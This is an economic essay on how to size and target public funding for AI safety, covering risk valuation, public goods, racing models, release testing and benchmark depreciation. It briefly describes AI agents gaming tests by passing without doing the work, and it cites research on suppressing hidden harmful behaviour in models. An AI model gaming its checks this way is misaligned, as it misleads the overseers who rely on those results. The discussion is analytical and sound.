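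One proposed set of measures includes vaccines, early detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Its proponents expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of under 9 billion, a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. The measures would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.

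At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount the sum by 7 per cent a year, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, and get $646 billion. The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans alive now, so the measures pass the test without counting anyone born later. If the risk fell by 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the ratio would be about 8.

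This supports a broad programme against catastrophes, but it says less about AI safety. Shulman and Thornley allot at most $10 billion of the $400 billion to AI, so the programme as a whole could be worth its cost even if the AI research achieved nothing, provided the other measures did enough. On the same assumptions, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The pandemic measures have firmer support, because governments can estimate from experience how often a disease as damaging as Covid-19 appears. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States.

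Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), had earlier used the value of life to argue that people should pay a great deal to avoid catastrophic risks. Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a forerunner of their approach. They cite Matheny as an example of a practice they reject, which is to count future generations when estimating the cost of saving a life and then compare the result with the limits governments use for people alive today.

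Shulman and Thornley object to counting possible future lives in full, because almost any programme would then pass a cost-benefit test. A hypothetical programme that costs $10 billion and saves 1,000 people now living costs $10 million per life, which is close to the limit of what American agencies will pay. If the analyst also counts 999,000 people who might live later, the cost falls to $10,000 per life. Shulman and Thornley also expect voters to reject a government that imposed heavy costs on them for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They would count future generations only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American would give $5 a year, that would justify spending about $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

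David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenges the largest valuations on different grounds. He argues that a high risk of extinction, if it continued, would soon cut humanity's future short. That would weaken the common argument that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because the risk is high and the future could be very long.

If humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century, it can expect to last about five centuries, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains about a twentieth of a century. If the risk were 1 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last about 100 centuries, and the same cut would gain a whole century, so it is worth 20 times as much in the safer world.

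The gain can still be enormous if the danger is temporary. Believers in a "time of perils" expect risk to be high now and very low later, so that surviving this century would secure a long future. One argument for this view, according to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's work, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers it the best argument available but doubts it succeeds, because new technology may create risks faster than extra spending removes them.

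Thorstad's challenge only slightly weakens arguments that count only people now alive. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent a century, a 40-year-old with 40 years left would face a further chance of about 9 per cent of dying in one. That lowers the value of surviving this decade's dangers by less than a tenth. His argument therefore weakens the case for almost unlimited spending, but not the case for a cost-benefit test of the kind Shulman and Thornley propose.

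### From small risks to extinction

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, but both calculations apply it to larger ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death won't necessarily pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 chance, and may not have the money. Jones's model partly allows for this, because it treats each dollar given up as a greater loss when people consume less. Shulman and Thornley extrapolate less, since their measures would lower each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, fairly close to the risks researchers have studied.

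The other difficulty is that extinction would kill everyone at once. Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that Jones has to treat the cost of extinction as the sum of the costs of the individual deaths. Lashkari also asks whether the two are equal in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

Chevalier looks at what the United States has paid to protect itself from asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people at risk, the money prevented about 4,100 deaths on average, at around $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses.

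The estimate is rough, because Chevalier has to guess that the programme halved the risk. It also reflects what the government paid, which may be less than citizens wanted. She cites a survey in which 60 per cent of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. People may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and each country may hope that another will pay. Chevalier still agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

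The argument from self-interest is also stronger than the objection implies. People who care only about their own deaths should pay the same to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death whether they would die alone or with everyone else. People who also care about their children, their country or later generations have reason to pay more to prevent extinction. Adding up individual deaths is therefore a reasonable starting point, although nobody has measured how much higher or lower the right figure is.

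### How well the money works

The more serious weakness is that both calculations assume the effect of spending instead of measuring it. Jones offers his elasticity of 0.01 as plausible but gives no data on safety research to support it. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a very large number of worlds like ours and claiming that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar but acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail.

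Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.3 per cent of a year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. Part of the gap arises because their programme covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. But the two papers' estimates of what the money would achieve differ too widely for the papers to count as independent confirmation of the same budget.

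Uncertainty about effectiveness isn't by itself a reason to spend nothing. Suppose a $100 million programme has a 10 per cent chance of lowering every American's risk of death by 1 in a million, and otherwise has no effect. It prevents 34 deaths on average, worth $340 million, so it passes the test even though it will probably have no effect. Refusing to fund it because nobody has proved that it works would mean guessing that its effect is zero.

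By the same reasoning, the expected benefit disappears if the programme also has a 10 per cent chance of raising the risk by 1 in a million. In Jones's model, spending can be useless but never harmful, so none of his 10 million simulations covers this possibility. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) fears that suddenly adding $100 billion a year could do harm, because many people working to reduce the risk from AI accuse others in the field of making it worse.

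Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would also change how quickly or how widely companies develop AI. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay useful medical research, and that loss doesn't appear in a safety budget. A funder who weighs the harm averted against only the money spent will overrate a project that causes such losses.

### From a large total to the next grant

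A case for spending a large total can be sound without showing which projects deserve the money. In his August slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, and then asks what some effective strategies might be. But the amount worth spending depends on what those strategies are.

The average return can be good even when some grants are worthless, as with the ten standards projects in the earlier example. Extra money may also buy less than the earlier money did. If testers are as scarce as Kratsios told Congress they are, a sudden increase in budgets might mostly raise their pay.

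The value of a grant also depends on what other people fund. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading, and a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation if it does, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Either project alone lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second lowers it by only 0.25. A funder who adds up the separate estimates will count a reduction of 1 percentage point, but the two projects together lower the risk by 0.75.

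Shulman and Thornley can reply that the best opportunities are probably still open. They estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. When so little money has gone into a problem, the next grant may well do more good than the average grant in a much larger programme. That is a reason to look for projects, but each one still needs an estimate of the harm it would avert.

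The estimate can be simpler for comparing projects that address the same danger than for setting a national budget. If one project removes 2 per cent of a risk and another removes 1 per cent at the same cost, the first is better whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The funder needs to know the size of the risk only to compare the projects with work on other dangers or to decide whether either is worth funding.

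## The case for judging the spending as a public good

A project can avert a lot of harm and still be a poor use of public money, because a developer might have paid for it anyway. A funder who applies the public-good criterion looks for work that is worth more than it costs but no firm will pay for, because most of the benefits go to others.

AI developers have less reason to prevent harms that fall on many people, take years to appear or are hard to trace to their source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts.

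### Adding up what everyone would pay

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good to supply in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). A laboratory that buys a computer chip compares the price with its own gain, because nobody else can use the chip at the same time. Everyone can use the same unit of a public good, so a funder should add their gains together. Supply should grow until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to all of them:

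*sum of everyone's marginal benefits = marginal cost*

A marginal benefit or cost is the benefit or cost of one more unit. Suppose five laboratories can share a testing tool. Each unit is one more set of tests and costs $30 million, and each laboratory values the *q*-th unit at $(20 − 2*q*) million. People outside the laboratories may also gain, and the last column shows the case where their combined gain is $20 million from every unit.

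| Unit | Worth to each laboratory ($m) | Worth to all five ($m) | Worth to all five and outsiders ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 90 | 110 |
| 4th | 12 | 60 | 80 |
| 7th | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| 8th | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 9th | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 10th | 0 | 0 | 20 |

No laboratory will buy even the first unit on its own, because it would pay $30 million for something worth $18 million to it. For the five laboratories together, however, the efficient number is seven units, which cost $210 million and bring $420 million in benefits. If outsiders' gains also count, the efficient number rises to nine.

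The laboratories could agree to share the cost, but each would do better by staying out while the others paid. If all five join, they buy seven units, and each pays $42 million for benefits of $84 million. If one refuses, the other four still find six units worth buying. The one that refused gets $78 million of benefits for nothing, which leaves it $36 million better off than if it had joined. Samuelson saw that people would pretend to want a public good less than they do, which is why a funder cannot simply ask the laboratories what the tool is worth.

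### Where public money changes the outcome

Under the productivity criterion, a large saving for firms counts in a project's favour. Under the public-good criterion, it is a reason to leave the work to firms. Suppose three projects cost $10 million each:

| Project | Gain to the developer ($m) | Gain to everyone, including the developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in a paid product | 14 | 20 |
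| A published test for dangerous knowledge | 2 | 18 |
| A published test for a very rare fault | 0 | 8 |

The first project has the highest social return, but the developer will pay for it anyway, so a grant would add nothing. The second would leave society $8 million better off and will not happen without help. The third is not worth funding because it costs more than its benefit is worth, even though all of that benefit goes to other people.

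Public money should therefore go where the social return most exceeds the private return, among projects that are worth their cost. The exception is when a firm has almost enough reason to act on its own. If a developer would gain $9 million from a $10 million project that is worth $19 million to everyone, a grant of a little over $1 million is enough to get it done. But a developer who hopes for a grant will understate its gain.

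### How separate efforts combine

In the example of the testing tool, a unit is equally useful no matter who pays for it. Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that some public goods depend instead on the largest single effort or on the smallest. Scott Barrett applied the distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Limiting climate change depends on all countries' combined emissions cuts. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, while smallpox could return from any country that failed to eliminate it.

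The benefit from published safety methods depends mainly on the best single effort, because once one team has a method that works, other teams gain little by finding it again. Some duplication is still worthwhile when success is uncertain. Suppose each attempt costs $12 million and has a 30 per cent chance of producing a method worth $100 million. The first attempt is worth $30 million on average. The second matters only if the first fails, so it is worth $21 million, and the third is worth about $15 million. The fourth is worth about $10 million, which is less than it costs, so a funder should pay for three.

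Hirshleifer found that free-riding is especially severe when one success is enough to provide a good for everyone, because everyone would rather wait for somebody else to succeed. This strengthens the case for public funding. But discovering a safety method protects people only if developers use it. If any laboratory could cause a catastrophe, a single one that ignores the method can undo much of the benefit.

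Security against theft depends more on the weakest effort. Suppose five laboratories hold equally dangerous models, and a thief will try whichever is easiest to rob. The thief has a 2 per cent chance of success at four of them and a 20 per cent chance at the fifth. Halving the chance at the first four leaves the thief with a 20 per cent chance, while halving it at the fifth cuts it to 10 per cent. The fifth laboratory's security matters less if its model is much weaker than the others.

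Hirshleifer found that free-riding is usually milder here, because a party that cuts its effort also lowers its own protection. That incentive is weak when a stolen model would mostly harm outsiders. Paying the least careful laboratory to improve would also reward its carelessness, so the example supports a minimum security rule more than a grant.

The value of a pool of incident reports depends on the sum of what all the laboratories contribute. Suppose each of five laboratories sees 40 incidents a year, and one incident in 100 reveals a certain dangerous fault. A laboratory that relies on its own reports has a 33 per cent chance of seeing the fault within a year. If all five share their reports, each has an 87 per cent chance. If one laboratory reads the pool but withholds its own reports, its chance stays at 87 per cent while the others' falls to 80 per cent. If only contributors may read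 the pool, a laboratory that withholds its reports has only a 33 per cent chance, which gives it a strong reason to share.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the same three categories to AI more broadly. They suggest that breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) depend on the best effort. They say basic monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI depends on the weakest effort, and shared assessment standards depend on the sum of all efforts. They argue that standards need wide participation, partly because developers might otherwise move to places with looser rules.

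### Public, restricted and private work

The pool of reports shows that restricting access can sometimes solve a free-riding problem without public money. A funder therefore needs to know which parts of safety work other people can use, and whether anyone can block their access.

| What the money buys | Can many use it at once? | Can the owner exclude others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published safety method | Yes | No | Public |
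| A lower risk of a global catastrophe | Yes | No | Public |
| Incident reports for contributors only | Yes | Yes | Club |
| A public test that developers can train on | No, because use wears it out | No | Common |
| Computing time for one research team | No | Yes | Private |
| Adapting a model to one bank's records | No | Yes | Private |

Computing time is a private good, but a research team may use it to produce a method that everyone can use. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the scarce inputs to safety research, such as specialised staff, from the knowledge it produces. A funder should therefore classify a grant as a public or private good by its result.

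The funder can also influence whether the work becomes a public good by setting conditions on the grant. A developer that receives funding for a testing method could keep the method secret, sell access to it or publish it, and only publication makes it a public good. But publishing a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, so sharing it only with a restricted group may do more good.

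### Where the label fits and where it misleads

Blomquist and colleagues think the public-good framing fits safety knowledge well. Safety researchers have tended to publish their papers and software freely, and a technique for making models more reliable in one country can protect people in another. The framing also explains why governments may need to coordinate, because each can benefit from work that others pay for.

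One powerful government may still gain from paying alone. If its own residents gained more than $30 million from the first unit of the testing tool, it would buy that unit even if no other country contributed. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately can still provoke a race.

They also fear that the framing could weaken accountability. A few developers and states create most of the danger, and calling safety everyone's responsibility makes it easier for them to do less. Countries that mostly import AI may worry that they will bear the cost of safety rules written elsewhere. Poorer countries raised a similar concern in climate negotiations, and governments agreed on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

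Some safety research also makes models more powerful, so a state may refuse to share it with a rival. Blomquist and colleagues think funders can separate incident procedures, access controls and tools that detect harmful content from work on capabilities. They find this much harder for alignment research and work that makes systems more reliable. Developers may also describe ordinary product improvements as safety work to win credit or money.

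Another weakness is that "public good" is a broad label. Blomquist and colleagues compare four international statements from 2024, which between them treat safety protocols, scientific knowledge, the ability to govern AI and the infrastructure for developing it as public goods. A funder could justify almost any AI project under one of these headings. Blomquist and colleagues do not recommend particular policies, but they advise matching the solution to the problem, because an international agreement wastes effort if one firm can fix the fault by itself.

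### An insurer that counts several firms' losses

Private institutions can capture some of the benefits that one firm's safety research gives to others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers spend too little on such research because they pay the full cost upfront while much of the benefit goes to competitors. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research for the paper.

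Trout's framework starts from a market in which courts can hold developers liable. Developers may still take too little care, for example because the damage could exceed everything they own, or because they are racing for customers. Insurance can increase the risk, since a firm takes less care when someone else will pay. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and research outweigh this effect. Trout supports the framework with cases from other industries but does not estimate the effect for AI.

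He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), that covers a few leading developers against catastrophes. Suppose a safety method costs $30 million and would save each of five developers $10 million in expected damages. None would buy it alone, but a mutual that insured all five would save $50 million in expected claims. The mutual would add up the developers' benefits much as Samuelson's rule requires.

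The mutual would still not count any harm beyond the limit of its policies. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost $100 billion, but the mutual would pay at most $10 billion. A method that cuts the chance by a tenth is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the mutual, which would refuse to pay $30 million for it. Insurers have even less reason to prevent a disaster so large that nobody would be left to claim. Trout does not expect the right kind of insurer to appear on its own, so he proposes that governments require developers to buy this cover. Developers would also be barred from using insurers they own to meet the requirement.

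### Races in which everyone shares the hazard

A laboratory that fears losing a race has a further reason to neglect safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research on more capable AI. Each devotes 5 per cent to safety. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

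A laboratory that adds to the danger counts the possible loss of its own business but not of its two rivals', so it counts only a third of the industry's loss. It also counts the prize it might win, although the industry gains nothing from who wins it. Gan calculates how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it:

*required reduction = number of laboratories × monthly discount rate + reward for beating rivals*

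Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk. With a discount rate of 0.25 per cent and a reward of 7.5 per cent, three racing laboratories would each require a reduction of about 8.3 per cent to accept a delay. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent.

In Gan's main example, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If each laboratory counted all the danger it added but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33 per cent. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, but each laboratory still ignored its rivals' losses, it would be 12 per cent. Under a common rule, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. Making laboratories pay for the harm they might cause would therefore greatly reduce the risk, but competition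 would still push them to go too fast.

The race also reduces what safety spending achieves. Suppose a published method makes safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the model, they use some of the extra safety to go faster, so it falls only to 66 per cent. A funder should therefore claim credit for a reduction of 9 percentage points rather than 12.

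*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from different assumptions. It assumes that safety knowledge advances at a constant rate that firms cannot change, and that the danger grows as AI capabilities move further ahead of it. Even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI possibly can, self-interested firms can still settle into racing. Faster research therefore does not guarantee that they will slow down, which is one reason to pay for ways of making agreements between rivals credible.

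Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the jointly best pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories would probably withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

The size of these effects depends on assumed figures. Gan takes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. If the chance is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan leaves out customers' gains from earlier AI and the losses a catastrophe would impose on people outside the laboratories. He also lets each laboratory choose its pace only once, whereas real laboratories could respond to each other over time.

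### When firms may buy too much checking

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a reason to doubt that firms always buy too little of anything that makes AI safer. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that pursue both profit and a false measure of success, such as passing a test without doing the work. Owners know this but cannot fully control how the agents use the capacity. The more capacity the agents divert from useful work, the greater the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy.

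Each firm ignores three effects of adding AI capacity:

- When all firms expand, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work then earns less, so agents divert more capacity.
- A greater chance of a common loss also makes useful work less attractive to the agents, because the loss would cut profits but not their test scores.
- The common loss itself harms everyone.

In the one-industry version, these effects lead firms to install too much AI. In a numerical example, the best amount is about 14 per cent below what the market chooses. With two industries, the result can reverse. If device makers install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Agents in the software industry then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion can fall.

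In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for output verification, such as hidden tests that an agent cannot easily game. Checks make a firm's agent more useful, but when every firm adds them, all firms want more workers and wages rise, which offsets part of the gain. Firms would buy slightly too many checks if there were no common risk, but with common risk they may buy too many or too few. Still, moving a little money from AI capacity to checking raises welfare in the one-industry model, because agents divert less and a common loss becomes less likely.

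These conclusions assume that the firms within each industry are small and identical and that the supply of workers is fixed. Pinter has no data on how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked four AI models for plausible values. Their central answers, which are guesses, implied a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. His model still gives a funder a reason to check, before subsidising a safety measure, whether firms are neglecting it.

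### How much to spend

A project can be a public good without being worth funding. A published test is a public good whether it prevents a disaster or nobody uses it. Under Samuelson's rule, a funder should stop when one more unit costs as much as it is worth to everyone combined, but the funder can apply the rule only by knowing what each unit is worth to everyone.

In AI safety, the least certain benefit is often the largest. In the example of the testing tool, the efficient budget is $210 million if outsiders gain nothing, $240 million if they gain $10 million from each unit, and $270 million if they gain $20 million. If they gained more than $30 million from every unit, no matter how many the funder had already bought, the funder should never stop buying. In practice, their gains would eventually shrink, but the funder would have to estimate when.

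Most of what outsiders gain from safety work is harm averted, so the funder still needs the same uncertain estimates of risk as before. If lawmakers could not choose between $20 million and $100 million for CAISI, agreeing that testing is a public good would not settle the amount. The criterion does give funders a reason to reject projects that firms would fund anyway, even when the measured benefits are high.

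### Who pays

Samuelson's rule also leaves open who should pay. One method that seems fair is to charge everyone what the last unit is worth to them. For nine units of the testing tool, each laboratory would pay $2 million a unit and taxpayers would pay $20 million a unit on behalf of outsiders, which comes to $180 million of the $270 million bill. If outsiders value the tool because it protects them from the laboratories' models, the public would be paying most of the cost of preventing harm by others.

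Public money can also replace private money. If a developer had planned to spend $10 million testing a model before release, and a government institute runs the same tests for free, the developer saves $10 million and nobody is safer. The institute would do more good with tests that the developer had no plans to run.

Governments can secure a public good without paying for all of it. Tsoy points out that audits and fines raise safety investment at little public expense, though they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies avoid those effects but need public funds. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any laboratory that releases a leading model to also publish a small version of it, between 0.5 and 5 per cent of its size, for outside researchers to study.

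They estimate that a small model would cost a developer about $93,000, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a leading one. This includes computing and hosting but not staff or the security review they also want. The benefit depends on whether safety methods that work on small models also work on large ones. They cite an experiment in which researchers found a way to suppress a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The method also worked when transferred to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it reduced the behaviour from nearly 100 per cent of trials to under 5 per cent. That is encouraging, but those models are far smaller than the ones the rule is meant to make safer.

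A levy would let a government charge developers and still choose the projects itself. With seven units of the testing tool, a levy of $42 million on each laboratory would cover the whole cost and leave each with a net gain of $42 million. Designing a real levy is harder because laboratories differ. The effect also depends on which industry pays. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity raises the welfare of the whole economy if it falls on one industry and lowers it if it falls on the other.

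Taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay when the government cannot impose a levy on whoever created the danger. For example, a government may need to test a freely downloadable model from a foreign developer, or from one that has gone out of business. The country's residents would benefit from the results, and there may be nobody else to charge.

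## The case for judging evaluations by the decisions they improve

Testing an AI model makes people safer only if somebody acts differently after seeing the result, for example by delaying a release, repairing a fault or limiting who can use the model. A funder can therefore compare how well a decision is likely to turn out with the test result and without it. This difference is called the *value of information*.

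A test that cannot change a decision has no value for that decision, however accurate the test is. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this for firms that monitor AI systems already in use. If a firm has no engineers free to make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, testing does not change its expected losses from failures. They conclude that a firm cannot judge its testing budget separately from its repair budget.

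### A release decision

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing it gains $2 billion if it is safe and loses $20 billion if it is dangerous, counting everyone's gains and losses. Holding it back yields nothing. Without a test, releasing it is worth $0.9 billion on average:

*95% × $2 billion − 5% × $20 billion = $0.9 billion*

With a perfect test, the developer would release the model only if it was safe, for an expected value of 95 per cent of $2 billion, or $1.9 billion. The test adds $1.0 billion, which is the most any test of this model can be worth.

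A more realistic test might catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. If the developer holds back whatever the test flags, it avoids $0.8 billion of expected losses and gives up $0.19 billion of expected gains:

*value of the test = losses avoided − gains given up = $0.61 billion*

The developer is right to hold back a flagged model, because it has about a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it loses money on average whenever that chance is above 9 per cent. If the chance of danger before testing were only 0.5 per cent, however, a flag would raise it to about 4 per cent, and releasing the model would still be the better choice. The developer would then release it whatever the result, so the test would not improve the decision.

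| Chance of danger before testing | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test ($bn) | Value of the imperfect test ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 10% | Hold back | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 40% | Hold back | 1.2 | 0 |

The test is valuable when a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing, because a pass lets the developer release a model it would otherwise have held back. If that chance is 40 per cent, the developer would hold the model back even after a pass, because it would still be too likely to be dangerous. The test is therefore worth most when the decision is close.

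The test's value also depends on the developer's other options. Suppose a restricted release to trusted customers gains $1.5 billion if the model is safe and loses $1 billion if it is dangerous. At a 0.5 per cent chance of danger, the developer should now restrict a flagged model, and the test, which was worthless without this option, is worth about $26 million.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a similar choice as a game between an attacker and a defender. A public release gives both players the newest model, while a restricted early release gives it only to the defender. In a case study of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted release was better at every cost examined. The best head start for the defender was 12 or 24 rounds, depending on the setting.

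### Matching the test to the decision

A test can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from materials science, where the benchmark tested models on a material's formation energy but the decision depended on a different property, its band gap. Across 15 models, decisions based on the benchmark were wrong for 20.3 per cent of candidate materials.

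The remedy was to measure the band gap directly wherever the benchmark left the decision unsettled. This was cheaper overall as long as each measurement cost less than 20.7 per cent of the cost of a wrong decision. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, a measurement is worth buying for less than $207. A funder can use the same kind of break-even price to decide whether to pay for more evidence about an AI model.

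*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for the published report to explain which results would lead a developer to release, repair or redesign a model. A funder could make both practices a condition of a grant. Some tests inform decisions that nobody has planned yet, such as a future law. A funder can count that benefit too, discounted for the chance that the decision never arises.

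### Why tests wear out

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures them by their "time horizon". It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a predicted 50 per cent chance of completing.

METR's method for estimating a model's time horizon needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. A developer that had promised stronger security for any model with a horizon above 40 hours could not have told from that result whether the promise applied.

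METR expanded its task set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* already called the new set "nearly saturated". By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. These replaced the tasks that were no longer useful, but the problem continues. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

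Even a reliable score can mislead someone who uses it in a rule. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Scores also apply only to the kind of work tested. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

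Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this wearing out into a model. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and each task is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best AI systems can manage. If every leading system passes a task, or every one fails it, the task cannot tell them apart. A task also loses value through exposure, when developers train their systems on it or on others like it:

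*usefulness of a task = closeness to the best systems' ability × (1 − exposure)*

The benchmark's validity is the sum of its tasks' usefulness, weighted by each task's importance. In the model, halving validity doubles the random error in a score.

In the release example, exposure might reduce the share of dangerous models the test catches from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, which would cut the test's value from $610 million to $210 million. Alternatively, exposure might make the tasks so easy that safe models with good safeguards trigger the flag too. Once the test flags more than about 42 per cent of safe models, it is worth nothing, because the developer would do better to ignore it, even though it still provides some information.

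### Who will replace the worn-out tasks

Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing old tasks gets more expensive as AI improves. Whoever writes the new tasks has to know a field well, understand how AI systems fail, and come up with problems that the best systems cannot yet solve. Few people can do this, and hiring many people with less expertise mostly adds easy tasks.

The evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, they earned 15 to 25 per cent more an hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That supports the claim that the necessary skill is scarce, but a premium of that size would not make new tests unaffordable. The model also relies on an unmeasured assumption that costs rise ever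 more steeply.

AI systems might eventually write the tests themselves. METR asked some AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. For now, this result supports Esposito and Zhang's view that good tests need human experts.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that good benchmarks are underfunded because they are public goods whose makers capture only part of the value. Developers, meanwhile, have a reason to pay for benchmarks on which their own models do well, so there may be too many of these and too few independent ones.

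### Entering the loss as depreciation

An accountant deals with a machine that wears out by writing down its value each year. Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark in the same way:

*next year's validity = (1 − depreciation rate) × this year's validity + renewal*

Suppose a test suite costs $10 million to build and improves decisions by $8 million in its first year. If nobody renews it and its benefits shrink by the same percentage every year, their present value is:

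*first-year benefit ÷ (discount rate + depreciation rate)*

With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the results are:

| Yearly depreciation | Present value of benefits ($m) | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 16 |
| 20% | 32 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 9.4 | 0.9 |

A funder who assumed that the suite would last for decades, as the encryption standard AES has, could overestimate its benefits more than tenfold. One way to estimate how fast the suite loses value is to count the tasks that still separate the leading models. If 60 did last year and 30 do now, the suite has lost about half its value. This estimate is rough, because a test's value to a particular decision can fall to zero much sooner.

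A funder can use the same formula to decide how much to pay for renewal. At 50 per cent depreciation, replacing the lost half of the suite adds $4 million of benefits in the following year. Those benefits also shrink by half each year, so they are worth $7.3 million in total. The funder should therefore buy the new tasks if they cost $5 million, but let the suite decline if they cost $8 million.

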